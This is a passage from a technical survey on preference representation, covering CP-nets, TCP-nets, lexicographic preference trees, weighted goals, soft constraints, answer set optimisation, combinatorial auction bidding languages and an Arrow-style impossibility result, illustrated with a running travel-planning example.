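Sometimes two attributes each affect the preference over the other. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a diner who prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine. The graph needs an arrow in each direction because the diner's preference over food depends on the wine and vice versa.

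This net is consistent. From meat with white wine, the diner can improve by changing either the food or the wine, and the same is true of fish with red wine. The diner therefore prefers both matching meals to both mismatched ones. No improving flip leads away from a matching meal, so the two matching meals are incomparable and both are undominated. No CP-net without cycles can represent these preferences, because such a net always has a single best alternative. The forward sweep cannot start because neither attribute comes first. The driver in the previous section for whom parking was worth 30 points has preferences of this kind over transport and parking.

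The second example has the same graph but different tables. It has two yes-or-no attributes, x and y, and four rules:

- If x is yes, then y is better as yes.
- If x is no, then y is better as no.
- If y is yes, then x is better as no.
- If y is no, then x is better as yes.

The first two rules favour making y match x, and the last two favour making x differ from y. Starting with yes for both, we can improve by changing x to no, then y to no, then x to yes, then y to yes. This brings us back to the start, so every alternative is preferred to itself and no ranking satisfies the net. Each table is complete and consistent on its own, so checking the tables one at a time will not reveal the problem. Testing consistency can be very slow for large nets with cycles, as a later section explains.

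Fargier and Mengin instead take each statement to mean "at least as good as", so a cycle of flips makes its alternatives equally good and does not produce a contradiction. This is a reasonable way to describe a state of knowledge, but it would turn four strict preferences into ties that nobody stated.

Researchers disagree about how much cycles matter in practice. Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of intuitive examples, because a cycle makes all its attributes equally important, though they mention web pages where the best way to show each item depends on its neighbours. Goldsmith and colleagues consider nets without cycles too limited even for some simple choices. They cite a result showing that, for yes-or-no attributes, such nets fit only an exponentially small share of all strict rankings, although for two attributes the share is still 16 out of 24. Preferences for things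 that match, such as food and wine or a car and a parking space, seem common enough to me that a modeller should check for them.

Merging food and wine into one attribute with four values removes the cycle, but the definition then requires a strict ranking of all four. The diner has to rank meat with red wine against fish with white, a comparison the original statements left open.

### Large tables and missing preferences

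The tables grow quickly with the number of parents. An attribute with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ rows, so ten parents require 1,024. Parents with many values also make the tables large. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (Yaman and desJardins, 2007) gives the example of an online auctioneer who prefers payment by cheque up to $50 and by credit card above that. If the price can take 1,000 values, the table for payment has 1,000 rows, even though the preference changes only once.

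Dividing prices into two groups would shorten the table, but the auctioneer could no longer express a preference for $40 over $30. Yaman and desJardins keep all the prices and use the two groups only in the tables of attributes that depend on price. Their method requires that preferences over price always run either from high to low, as a seller's do, or from low to high, as a buyer's do, and that a single cut-off is enough for all the dependent attributes.

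Goldsmith and colleagues let a rule use a logical formula as its condition. The statement "if all ten conditions hold, plane rather than car; otherwise, car rather than plane" then replaces a table of 1,024 rows. But someone has to check that the formulas cover every case without contradicting each other. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every net.

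Indifference can make even a net without cycles inconsistent. Suppose the traveller does not mind whether to leave now or later, all else equal, but still prefers the plane for trips now and the car for trips later. For any one city, this gives

fly now ≻ drive now ∼ drive later ≻ fly later ∼ fly now.

The traveller's stated preferences contradict each other because they imply that flying now is better than flying now. The traveller probably meant that flying now is as good as driving later, but those plans differ on two attributes, so the statement does not belong in a CP-net. Boutilier and colleagues avoid such contradictions by allowing indifference between two values of an attribute if the rankings of its children are the same for both.

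Leaving the row for timing empty is often better. No flip then changes the timing, so the contradiction disappears. The sweep has to try both now and later, and it returns two undominated plans, flying to city 3 now and driving there later. In general, the sweep can produce the undominated alternatives one at a time, each in time proportional to the number of attributes. There may be a great many, since all 2ⁿ alternatives are undominated if every table for n yes-or-no attributes is empty.

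An empty row also changes why plans are incomparable. Without a preference on timing, no chain of flips in any direction connects trips that leave now with trips that leave later. Calegari and colleagues call such alternatives strongly incomparable, and regard the gap as hard to fill because the person may lack the information. In the complete net, flying now to city 1 and driving now to city 3 are only weakly incomparable, because the traveller has preferences on every attribute but has not compared these combinations. Calegari and colleagues suggest resolving weak incomparability by adding a dependency between attributes. This would not work for the trip, because any dependency that settled the pair would contradict the traveller's existing statements.

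## Saying that one attribute matters more than another

A CP-net cannot express statement (a), which ranks every trip now above every trip later, or the trade-off (d), which changes city and transport together. Wilson devised a more general conditional statement that covers (a), and Fargier and Mengin use a version that also covers (d). A statement of this kind gives each attribute one of four roles:

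- Condition: both alternatives must have the values that the condition requires.
- Compared: the better alternative has one combination of values and the worse alternative another, with a different value on every compared attribute.
- Free: each alternative may have any value.
- Held equal: the two alternatives must have the same value. This is the role of every attribute that the statement doesn't mention.

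Fargier and Mengin write such a statement as α | V : w ≥ w′, where α is the condition, V the set of free attributes, and w and w′ the better and the worse combination. All five of the traveller's statements fit this form:

| Statement | Condition | Compared | Free | Held equal | Pairs ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | none | now over later | city, transport | none | 36 |
| (b) | none | city 3 over city 1 over city 2 | none | timing, transport | 12 |
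| (c) | now | plane over car | none | city | 3 |
| (d) | now | city 1 by plane over city 3 by car | none | none | 1 |
| (e) | later | car over plane | city | none | 9 |

As in a CP-net, one alternative beats another if a chain of statements leads from one to the other. The statements rank 61 pairs directly. Chains add three more, all for trips that leave now: flying to city 3 beats driving to city 1 or city 2, and flying to city 1 beats driving to city 2.

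### Why some attributes have to be free

Fargier and Mengin show what free attributes add with an example of two yes-or-no attributes, A and B. Yes is better on both, and A matters more, so the order from best to worst is

(yes, yes), (yes, no), (no, yes), (no, no).

If each statement may compare only one attribute and must hold the other equal, as in a CP-net, then ranking (yes, no) against (no, yes) requires a third alternative that lies between them. There is none, because the other two alternatives are the best and the worst, so such statements can't rank the pair. The statement "yes rather than no on A, whatever B" ranks it directly.

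A statement that compares both attributes, "(yes, no) rather than (no, yes)", would also work. With more attributes, avoiding free attributes this way makes the list of statements very long. Statement (a) alone would become 21 statements, one for each way city and transport can stay the same or change along with the timing.

Wilson's statements each compare the values of a single attribute, so they can express (a), (b), (c) and (e) exactly, but not (d). With the city as a free attribute, "If now, plane rather than car, whatever the city" implies that flying to city 1 beats driving to city 3, but it also implies that flying to city 2 beats driving to city 3, which the traveller never said.

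### Importance as an arrow: TCP-nets

Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, add importance to the graph of a CP-net and call the result a TCP-net, or tradeoffs-enhanced CP-net. They define attribute X as more important than attribute Y if, when two alternatives are equal on all other attributes, the one with the better value of X is always preferred, whatever value of Y each has. The ranking of X's values must not depend on Y, and the ranking of Y's values must not depend on X.

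An arrow from X to Y records that X is always more important than Y. If their relative importance depends on other attributes, the modeller draws a line without an arrowhead and attaches a table. One example in the paper is a traveller flying from Israel to a conference in the United States. On a daytime KLM flight, a stopover in Amsterdam matters more to the traveller than business class, but on a daytime British Airways flight, business class matters more than a stopover. The table has no entry for night flights with KLM, so the model does not specify which matters more on those flights.

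An arrow translates into conditional statements by making Y free in each preference in X's table. Wilson and Trabelsi (2011) note in *Pruning Rules for Constrained Optimisation for Conditional Preferences* that TCP-nets need only statements with at most one free attribute. Statement (a) has two, so no single arrow is equivalent to it. Wilson (2004) writes in *Consistency and constrained optimisation for conditional preferences* that the more general language can express much stronger statements of importance than TCP-nets can.

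In the trip example, though, the CP-net of the previous section needs only one more arrow, from timing to city. This arrow means that a trip that leaves now is preferred to one that leaves later with the same transport, whatever their cities, so driving now to city 2 beats driving later to city 3. Driving now to city 2 is the worst trip that leaves now, and driving later to city 3 is the best that leaves later, so all of (a) follows.

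Statement (e) needs a line between transport and city, with a table that makes transport more important if the traveller leaves later. The table has no entry for leaving now. With these two additions, the net ranks 63 of the 66 pairs, up from 48.

The pair in (d) is still missing compared with the original statements. An entry making transport more important for trips now would again be too strong, because it would put flying to city 2 above driving to city 3. Brafman and colleagues recognise this problem for attributes with more than two values. For example, someone may accept a less attractive airline for a better departure time, but only if the airline is among their favourites. Brafman and colleagues suggest merging the two attributes into one. For the trip, (d) would then rank two of the six values of a "city and transport" attribute.

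New arrows can also contradict the preferences already in the net. A CP-net gives parents some priority over their children, so an importance arrow in the opposite direction makes the net inconsistent, as Ben Amor and colleagues point out. Brafman and colleagues prove that a TCP-net is consistent if its graph has no cycle in any situation. For this test, every attribute that affects the relative importance of two others also gets an arrow to each of them. The trip example passes this test because every arrow leads away from timing or, for later trips, from transport to city.

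For CP-nets without cycles, the proof constructs a ranking that compares alternatives on one attribute first. Which attribute comes next may depend on the first one's value.

### Lexicographic preference trees

A lexicographic preference tree, or LP-tree, is a preference model built on the order of importance among attributes. In the simplest version, each node has one attribute and a ranking of its values. A node may have a separate branch for each value, so that the next most important attribute can depend on that value. It may instead have a single branch, and the rankings further down can still depend on its value. No attribute appears twice on the same path.

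To compare two alternatives:

1. Start at the top of the tree.
2. If the alternatives have different values for the attribute at this node, the ranking at the node decides, and the comparison is over.
3. If they have the same value, follow the branch for that value and repeat step 2.
4. If the path ends before any node separates them, the tree doesn't rank them.

If every path contains every attribute and every table is a strict ranking, the fourth case never arises for two different alternatives, and the tree gives a complete ranking.

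For the trip, a tree with three nodes in a row is enough:

| Node | Attribute | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Timing | now ≻ later |
| 2 | Transport | if now, plane ≻ car; if later, car ≻ plane |
| 3 | City | city 3 ≻ city 1 ≻ city 2 |

Flying now to city 2 and driving now to city 3 tie at the first node, timing, because both leave now. The second node, transport, ranks flying above driving, so the first option is preferred and the cities are never compared. The full ranking is the one from the previous section in which timing decides first, then transport and then city, and it satisfies all five statements.

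### Two models that fit the same statements

The utility function with joint scores for timing and transport also satisfies all five statements. It scores flying now to city 2 at 105 and driving now to city 3 at 115, so it ranks these two in the opposite order from the tree. The two models agree on the other 65 pairs. If the flights to cities 1 and 3 sell out, a program using the tree will book the flight to city 2, while one using the utility function will send the traveller to city 3 by car.

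The difference comes from the form of the models. In fact, no other complete LP-tree with one attribute per node fits the five statements:

- Timing has to come first. If city came first, some later trips would beat some trips now, against (a). Transport cannot come first because its ranking depends on timing.
- For trips now, transport has to come before city. Otherwise driving to city 3 would beat flying to city 1, against (d).
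- For later trips, transport has to come before city because of (e).

A designer who chooses this family of models therefore assumes, without asking the traveller, that flying now to city 2 is better than driving now to city 3. Fitting every statement is a weak test of a model when the statements don't rank every pair of alternatives. A better test is to find a pair that two fitting models rank differently and ask the traveller which alternative they prefer. Here, one such question is enough to reject either the tree or the utility function.

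Fargier and Mengin's more general LP-trees avoid the problem by allowing several attributes at one node. Below "now", a single node can hold both city and transport, with a partial order over their six combinations that can leave the two open pairs unranked.

A method can also deliberately draw extra conclusions from the form of the model. Wilson and Trabelsi search for the best options under constraints, and count one option as at least as good as another if it ranks at least as high in every tree of a similar kind that satisfies the user's statements. This is much quicker to compute and yields more comparisons than the statements strictly imply, so fewer options remain undominated. Users should know that the list is shorter partly because of an assumption about priorities.

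### Importance between sets of goods

When people divide up goods, they often need to compare one item with several. Bouveret, Endriss and Lang (2009), in *Conditional Importance Networks*, designed a language for this, aimed at people who are reluctant or unable to put numbers on what they want. Each attribute records whether a person gets a particular good. The language assumes that more goods are always better, so it needs no tables for single attributes. A conditional importance network, or CI-net, is a set of statements of the form

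S⁺, S⁻ : S₁ ▷ S₂,

meaning "if I have everything in S⁺ and nothing in S⁻, I would rather have all of S₁ than all of S₂, all else equal".

Suppose some friends are dividing up camping gear, and one says, "If I get the tent but not the stove, I would rather have the sleeping bag than the lamp and the map together." This friend prefers the tent and the sleeping bag to the tent, the lamp and the map. Removing the map makes the second bundle worse, so the friend also prefers the tent and the sleeping bag to the tent and the lamp. The statement does not apply if the friend has the stove.

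"Whatever" statements need no separate notation here. "The tent rather than the sleeping bag, whatever happens with the lamp and the map" means that the tent alone is preferred to the sleeping bag, the lamp and the map together. That is the least favourable case for the tent, so if the preference holds there, it holds in all the others. The arrow from timing to city worked for the same reason.

Bouveret and colleagues prove that CI-nets can express every strict preference relation in which more goods are always better. This holds only if statements can have both types of condition and can compare large enough sets. For example, someone who would rather have the tent than all the other gear together needs a statement that compares the tent with all of that gear at once. TCP-nets cannot express this directly because they compare the importance of single attributes only.

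### Should one attribute always win?

*Strict priority* keeps the number of questions small. Suppose there are twenty yes-or-no attributes, with one order of importance and no conditions. An interviewer needs twenty questions to learn which value of each attribute is better. To learn which of two attributes matters more, the interviewer asks for a choice between two alternatives that differ only on those attributes, each having the better value on one. Inserting the attributes one by one into a sorted list takes at most 69 such questions. The total is at most 89, compared with more than 19 million for an arbitrary ranking of the same alternatives.

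A program can also compare alternatives quickly this way, because it only has to go down the list of attributes once. *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) gives the example of a buyer who looks first at a vehicle's body type, then its make, then its colour. A medium-priced blue Toyota sedan beats a cheap white Chevrolet sedan because both are sedans and the buyer prefers Toyotas. The program can give this reason in a few words. It would also rate two black Chevrolet trucks as equally good whatever their prices, because price is not on this buyer's list.

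Lexicographic choice also has some psychological support. In the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described a shortcut called "take the best", in which a person checks clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that separates the options. But they meant it for judgements of fact, such as which of two cities is larger. It makes lexicographic choice plausible as a way of saving effort, but does not show that people would stand by the results.

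The main objection to lexicographic preferences is that no gain on a less important attribute, however large, can make up for the smallest loss on a more important one. *Lexicographic Preferences over Random Availability Functions* (2025) states the underlying axiom, non-compensation, which goes back to Peter Fishburn. It requires preferences to depend only on the direction of the difference on each attribute, not its size. If A is better than B on exactly the attributes where C is better than D, and worse on exactly those where C is worse than D, then A ≽ B must hold if and only if C ≽ D does.

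For trips that leave now, flying to city 1 or city 2 is better than driving to city 3 on transport but worse on city. Flying to city 1 beats driving to city 3 by (d), so under non-compensation flying to city 2 must beat it too. A traveller who agrees with (d) but would rather drive to city 3 than fly to city 2 cares how much worse the city is, so no lexicographic order of transport and city fits their preferences.

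The objection is strongest for attributes such as price. A program that puts price first will book a ten-hour layover to save one cent. Sorting prices into bands only moves the problem to the edges of the bands. Ignoring small differences seems more natural, but it can produce a cycle. Take the rule "the cheaper flight wins if the fares differ by more than €20, and otherwise the shorter one wins":

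| Flight | Fare | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | €100 | 9 |
| B | €115 | 7 |
| C | €130 | 5 |

B beats A and C beats B, because in each pair the fares are close and the winner's journey is shorter. But A beats C, because it is €30 cheaper.

Strict priority is easier to defend when the leading attribute has few values and is almost a requirement, as timing is for the traveller. Even then, people may say "whatever" without considering the extreme case. An interviewer can check (a) with a single question, asking whether the traveller would rather drive to city 2 now than drive to city 3 later. Given the other statements, a yes confirms all 36 comparisons.

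### Between priority and weighing

A model can also weigh some attributes against each other and give the result strict priority over the rest. George and Ozaki (2025) study hierarchical models of this sort in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*. Each level contains one or more attributes, whose values the model combines, for example by adding them. A lower level counts only if the alternatives tie on every level above it.

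Their example comes from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a car should save in an unavoidable accident. One group has 1 adult, 4 children and no dogs, and the other has 2 adults, 3 children and 3 dogs. A model that compares the number of humans first and the number of children second chooses the first group, because both groups have five humans and the first has one more child. An adult can make up for a child at the first level, but no number of dogs can make up for either. Children count at both levels, which an LP-tree would not allow. Addition requires a common scale, as a Choquet integral does, and a count of lives provides one.

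George and Ozaki use these models to look for agreement between people whose statements may conflict. If the statements are compatible, the "middle ground" is all of them together. Otherwise, each statement in it must follow from what at least one person said and be compatible with each individual statement that anyone made. The middle ground must also be consistent, rule out at least one model, and be as strong as these requirements allow.

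Suppose one participant prefers the first group above and another prefers the second. Both can accept that the first group is at least as good as 2 adults, 3 children and no dogs. The first participant's choice implies this, since removing dogs never improves a group. The second participant's choice is compatible with it, since that choice may have depended on the dogs.

Such agreement does not always exist. In another example, one person's statement fits only a model based on attribute x alone, and the other's fits only a model based on y alone. No nontrivial consequence of either statement is compatible with the other. Some conflicts have several middle grounds that contradict each other, so people who want to use one still have to choose.

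## Weighted goals, soft constraints and bids

People often describe what they want as a list of conditions, such as "leave now" and "not city 2", without ranking the values of each attribute. In this section's languages, each condition is a goal that an alternative either satisfies or violates. A rule then turns the list into a preference over complete alternatives, and different rules can produce quite different preferences from the same list.

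### Adding the weights of satisfied goals

A weighted goal is a logical formula with a number attached. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, define the utility of an alternative as the sum of the weights of the goals it satisfies. Five goals describe the trip:

| Goal | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| now | 80 |
| now and plane | 25 |
| later and car | 40 |
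| city 3 | 35 |
| city 1 | 20 |

Flying now to city 3 satisfies the first, second and fourth goals and scores 80 + 25 + 35 = 140. Driving later to city 1 scores 40 + 20 = 60. All twelve totals match those of the GAI model that scored timing and transport together.

We can also rank alternatives by the total weight of the goals they violate, preferring the lower total, as Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004) do in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*. The five weights total 200, so flying now to city 3 has a penalty of 60, and the order of the plans stays the same. In another version, the penalty for a goal also grows with the number of yes-or-no values that would have to change to satisfy it. Driving now is one change away from "now and plane", which adds 25 points to the penalty, while driving later is two changes away and adds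 50.

Weighted goals amount to a GAI model in which each formula replaces a table. They save space when a condition involves many attributes but is easy to state. For example, one formula can represent a collector's willingness to pay to receive none of twenty goods, while a table over all twenty would have 1,048,576 entries.

### What the goals can express

Uckelman and colleagues work out what a modeller gains or loses by restricting the formulas and the weights. Their attributes are all yes-or-no, so the trip needs one attribute per city and a rule that exactly one holds.

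| Goals allowed | Weights | Utility functions the language can express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| single attributes, with or without "not" | any | exactly the additive ones |
| "and" of at most k attributes | any | exactly those in which at most k attributes interact at a time |
| "and" of any length, without "not" | any | all, each in exactly one way |
| "and" of any length, with "not" | positive | all that are never negative |
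| "and" and "or", without "not" | positive | all that are never negative and never fall when a "no" becomes a "yes" |

The third row may be surprising, since the traveller's goal "later and car" means "not now and not plane". We can remove the negations by starting every plan at 40 points and using the goals "now" (40), "plane" (−40) and "now and plane" (65). Flying now still gets 40 + 40 − 40 + 65 = 105 points before we count the city. The −40 is what a plan to leave later loses if the traveller flies instead of driving. It is easy to misread as a general dislike of flying, so the original list is much easier to check with the traveller.

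Removing "not" can also make the list far longer. Endriss (2009), in *Preference Representation*, proves this with a function that gives 1 to the empty bundle and 0 to every other bundle. One formula with "not" describes this function, but without "not", all 2ⁿ conjunctions must have a weight of 1 or −1. No shorter list exists because the representation is unique. Mixing "and" and "or" freely saves even more space. A formula that rewards bundles with an odd number of goods needs at most n² literals (attributes or their negations), but with conjunctions alone the number of goals grows exponentially with the square root of n.

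Positive weights on conjunctions describe goods that are worth more together, and positive weights on disjunctions describe goods that can replace each other. Some substitutes, however, also require negative weights on disjunctions. For example, if campers need two lamps and can choose from three, one lamp is worth 1 and two or three are worth 2. The lamps are substitutes, but representing these values with disjunctions requires a weight of 1 on each of the three pairs, such as "lamp A or lamp B", and −1 on "lamp A or lamp B or lamp C".

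A program can compare two alternatives just by checking each formula for both. Finding the best alternative is harder, and the section on computational complexity covers that problem.

### When the most important violated goal decides

Possibilistic logic, which Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and others developed from the 1980s onwards, needs only an order of priority among the goals, not weights. It ranks alternatives by the most important goal each one violates, and the less important that goal is, the better the alternative.

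The traveller's five weighted goals would not work under this rule. Every trip that leaves now violates "later and car", the goal with the second-highest weight, so all six would tie. The goals about transport have to become conditions that the other trips satisfy automatically:

| Priority | Goal |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | now |
| 2 | if later, car |
| 3 | if now, plane |
| 3 | not city 2 |
| 4 | city 3 |

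Flying now to city 3 violates no goal and comes first. Flying now to city 1 violates only the last goal and comes second. The other four trips that leave now tie, because each violates a goal of priority 3 and none more important. All six later trips tie at the bottom because they violate "now", and no other goal counts after that. Driving later to city 3 therefore ranks no higher than driving later to city 2, although the traveller prefers city 3 in every situation.

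This is called the drowning effect. Benferhat and colleagues (1993) used the term for a similar problem in reasoning from inconsistent information, where one contradiction makes possibilistic logic discard every less certain statement, including those unrelated to the contradiction. In the trip example, the effect is harmless as long as the traveller can fly now to city 3 or city 1. Once both flights sell out, the remaining trips that leave now all tie, so the program may send the traveller by car to city 2 even though city 3 is just as easy to book.

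Two refinements cure it. Discrimin ignores the goals on which two alternatives agree, and leximin counts the satisfied goals at each level of priority.

| Rule | What decides between two alternatives | Pairs of trips with a strict preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibilistic ("best-out") | which of them has the less important worst violation | 45 of 66 |
| Discrimin | which of them satisfies the most important goal on which they differ; incomparable if each satisfies one at that level | 64 of 66 |
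| Leximin | which of them satisfies more goals at the first level where the numbers differ | 65 of 66 |

Both refinements, discrimin and leximin, rank driving later to city 3 above driving later to city 2, because both options violate "now" but only the first satisfies "not city 2". Coste-Marquis and colleagues note that every strict preference under best-out also holds under discrimin, and every strict preference under discrimin also holds under leximin.

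Discrimin gives exactly the order that follows from the traveller's statements (a) to (e), including the two pairs it leaves incomparable. Flying now to city 2 satisfies "if now, plane" and violates "not city 2", while driving now to city 3 or city 1 violates the first goal and satisfies the second. Both goals have priority 3, so discrimin cannot rank flying to city 2 against either drive. Leximin adds two comparisons that the traveller never made. It counts one satisfied goal of priority 3 on each side, so the last goal decides. Driving to city 3 satisfies that goal and ranks above flying to city 2, while leximin treats flying to city 2 and driving to city 1 as equally good.

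Another drawback of counting is that repeating a goal can change the ranking. If the modeller lists "if now, plane" twice, perhaps in different words, leximin ranks flying now to city 2 above driving now to city 3. Repetition does not affect discrimin. Weighted goals can reproduce leximin, because summing the weights gives the same ranking when each weight exceeds the total of all the less important ones, as 12, 6, 2, 2 and 1 do for the trip.

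Endriss (2006), in *Preference Representation in Combinatorial Domains*, points out that best-out and leximin always give complete relations, so neither can leave two alternatives incomparable. Endriss also says that none of the three rules can express every preference relation, but this is wrong for discrimin as defined here. If we write one goal for each alternative, "at least as good as this one", and give all the goals the same priority, discrimin reproduces any reflexive and transitive relation. This is impractical with a million alternatives, because it requires a million goals.

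### One algebra for many kinds of constraint

An ordinary constraint, such as "no flights to city 3", rules out alternatives. A soft constraint instead grades each combination of values of the attributes it mentions. Researchers first developed separate theories for costs, priorities and probabilities. Two groups then showed that these theories share one structure: Thomas Schiex, Hélène Fargier and Gérard Verfaillie in *Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (1995), and Stefano Bistarelli, Ugo Montanari and Francesca Rossi in *Semiring-based Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization* (1997).

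Here, a semiring is a set of grades with two operations. One combines the grades from all the constraints into a grade for the whole alternative. The other returns the better of two grades.

| Kind of constraint | Grades | Combined by | Better grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | satisfied or violated | "and" | satisfied |
| Priorities | 0 to 1 | minimum | higher |
| Probabilities | 0 to 1 | product | higher |
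| Costs | 0 to infinity | sum | lower |

The order in which we combine grades must not matter, and adding a constraint must never improve a grade. Rewards therefore have to become penalties, as with the 200 points above. Combination must also distribute over choosing the better grade. For penalties, this means min(a, b) + c = min(a + c, b + c), so a program can drop the worse of two options before it processes the rest of the problem. Variable elimination, which found the best trip in the GAI model one attribute at a time, relies on this property, so it works for every row of the table.

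Constraint propagation is more demanding. It adds constraints that follow from the existing ones, so that a program can discard bad options early. Suppose that driving has a cost of 3 and the flights to city 3 have sold out. Any trip to city 3 then costs at least 3. If only the worst violation counts, we can add this as a new constraint without changing anything, because the worse of 3 and 3 is still 3. If costs are added together, the new constraint wrongly raises the cost of driving to city 3 to 6.

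This simple form of propagation is safe when combination is idempotent, that is, when combining a grade with itself gives the same grade. Minimum is idempotent, but sums and products are not. For sums, later methods move penalties between constraints instead of copying them, much as points can move between the tables of a GAI model without changing the totals. In the example, the program moves the 3-point penalty from the combination of city 3 and car to city 3 alone.

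Schiex and colleagues proved that an idempotent way of combining grades can't avoid drowning if there is any grade between perfect and forbidden. Avoiding drowning requires strict monotonicity: if one grade is better than another, it must remain better after both are combined with the same third grade, unless that grade rules the alternative out altogether. Suppose a violation a is worse than no violation but not fatal. By strict monotonicity, a combined with a must be worse than a combined with no violation, which is just a. But by idempotence, a combined with a equals a. A designer who wants to avoid drowning therefore has to give up the simple propagation that idempotence allows.

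Bistarelli and colleagues also allow partly ordered grades, such as pairs of a price and a travel time. If one trip costs €100 and takes nine hours and another costs €130 and takes five, the operation for the better grade returns €100 and five hours. No trip has that grade, so a program must keep both undominated trips, not just the combined grade.

### Preferences over the solutions of a logic program

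Sometimes it is hard even to specify which alternatives are possible. In answer set programming, a user describes a problem with logical rules, and a solver returns answer sets, which are sets of facts that satisfy the rules and that the rules support. Each answer set might represent a feasible timetable or travel plan. A problem can have thousands of answer sets, so researchers have added several ways to specify which are best.

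Answer set optimisation, which Gerhard Brewka, Ilkka Niemelä and Mirosław Truszczyński introduced in 2003, separates the rules for feasibility from the rules for preference. A preference rule lists options from best to worst under a condition, for example "if travelling now, plane before car". An answer set gets grade 1 on a rule if the best option holds, 2 if the next one does, and so on. It also gets grade 1 if the rule's condition fails. One answer set is preferred to another if it is at least as good on every rule and better on at least one.

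Such rules look like the rows of a CP-net but have a different meaning. In the CP-net, driving to a city now is preferred to driving there later, because changing only the timing from later to now is an improvement. Under answer set optimisation, the two are incomparable, because driving now has grade 2 on "if now, plane before car" and driving later has grade 2 on "now before later". To restore the preference, the user has to rank the timing rule above the transport rule.

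In 2015, Brewka, James Delgrande, Javier Romero and Torsten Schaub presented asprin, a system in which users can choose a ready-made type of preference, combine several or define their own. The solver finds one answer set, then keeps looking for a better one until none exists. Users can change what counts as "better" without changing the solver.

Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2025), in *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*, use preferences to ask what holds in the best solutions. In their main example, a couple, Mary and Bob, plan a Saturday evening. The logic program contains the facts about the babysitter, and says that the two go for pizza only together. Weighted statements describe a happy Saturday for each of them:

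| | Cinema | Pizza | Staying at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary | 40 | 20 | −10 |
| Bob | 10 | 40 | −30 |

The method scores an evening for the couple by taking the lower of their two individual scores. Pizza gives 20 and a joint trip to the cinema gives 10, so the couple's best evenings are those with pizza. To test a claim such as "when both are happiest, they have pizza", the solver first maximises this score and then looks for a counterexample among the best answer sets. A single run is enough for a claim of this form, and nobody has to read through the answer sets. Taking the lower score is a modelling decision that assumes Mary's and Bob's points are comparable. It also brings back a form of drowning, since an improvement for the happier person does not raise the joint score.

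### Bids for bundles

In a combinatorial auction, each bidder has to tell the auctioneer what every bundle of goods is worth to them. Bidding languages do this with atomic bids, each naming a bundle and a price. Endriss gives this example:

{a} for 2, {b} for 2, {c} for 1, {a, b} for 5.

If OR connects the bids, the auctioneer may accept any number of them that do not overlap. A bundle is worth the highest total from such a selection, so all three goods are worth 5 + 1 = 6. If XOR connects the bids, the auctioneer may accept only one, and the three goods are worth 5.

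OR and XOR suit different bidders. Suppose there are n goods and a bidder values each bundle at the sum of its goods' values. With OR, the bidder needs only n bids, one for each good. With XOR, the bidder needs a separate bid for every non-empty bundle, 2ⁿ − 1 in all, because only one bid can count and each bundle is worth more than any smaller bundle inside it. For twenty goods, that is 20 bids with OR and 1,048,575 with XOR.

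But OR cannot express substitutes. A camper who needs one tent and would pay 100 for either of two might bid 100 for each. Under OR, the auctioneer can accept both bids and charge 200 for two tents when the camper needs only one. No other list of OR bids helps, because under OR two bundles with no goods in common are together always worth at least the sum of their separate values. XOR handles this case with two bids. It can express any values that are zero for the empty bundle and never fall when goods are added.

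Auctions can combine the two, for example by letting a bidder join several XOR groups with OR. Another remedy is a dummy good that exists only on paper. If the camper adds the same dummy to both tent bids, the bids overlap and the auctioneer can accept only one.

Weighted goals express the camper's wish as "tent A or tent B", with weight 100. They are also easier to evaluate than OR bids. Uckelman and colleagues point out that with OR bids, computing what one bundle is worth to one bidder is NP-hard, because the program has to find the best selection of bids that do not overlap. XOR bids avoid this problem. They are weighted conjunctions in which a bundle is worth the highest satisfied weight instead of the sum. Craig Boutilier and Holger Hoos proposed bids that are themselves logical formulas, with prices on their parts as well as on the whole. In any of these languages, bidders still have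 to work out their values. Language models may help them do this, as a later section describes.

### Can one rule combine any set of criteria?

Sums, minima and priorities are ways of combining many criteria into one order. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, proved that no single rule can combine every possible set of criteria and also meet five reasonable requirements. Their subject was default reasoning, which draws conclusions from rules with exceptions. One of their examples is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so the two defaults support opposite conclusions about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

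Each criterion orders the alternatives, possibly with ties and gaps, and the rule has to produce an overall order. The requirements are:

- Collective rationality: the rule accepts any reflexive and transitive orders and always returns one.
- Pareto principle: if some criterion strictly prefers A to B and none prefers B to A, then A is better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall comparison of A and B depends only on how the criteria compare A and B.
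- No dictator: no criterion settles every comparison regardless of the others.
- Conflict resolution: if any criterion compares A and B, the overall order does too, if only by calling them equal.

With three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies all five. The proof adapts a mid-twentieth-century theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Majority rule, for example, can make the overall relation a cycle. Suppose flights A, B and C rank in that order on price, in the order B, C, A on travel time, and in the order C, A, B on comfort. Then A beats B on price and comfort, B beats C on price and time, and C beats A on time and comfort.

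If we keep the other four requirements, one criterion must be a dictator, meaning that its ranking always prevails. Where it ranks two alternatives equally, a second criterion decides, then a third, as in a lexicographic order. Doyle and Wellman find this too rigid, because the leading criterion prevails even if all the others favor the opposite choice. A designer also has to place every new criterion in the order, which defeats the purpose of a general rule.

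They discuss several ways out:

- *Add strength of preference.* If the criteria say how much better A is than B, and these amounts are comparable from one criterion to another, a weighted sum works. Both kinds of information are necessary. Comparing strengths only within each criterion does not help at all, and comparing levels only between criteria leads to rules that are almost dictatorial.
- *Restrict the criteria.* A goal that an alternative either satisfies or violates has only two levels. Counting satisfied goals then gives a transitive order and meets the other requirements, which is why weighted goals escape the theorem. Three levels are already too many, since Doyle and Wellman prove that the result holds for ordinary default rules, each of which sorts states of belief into three levels.
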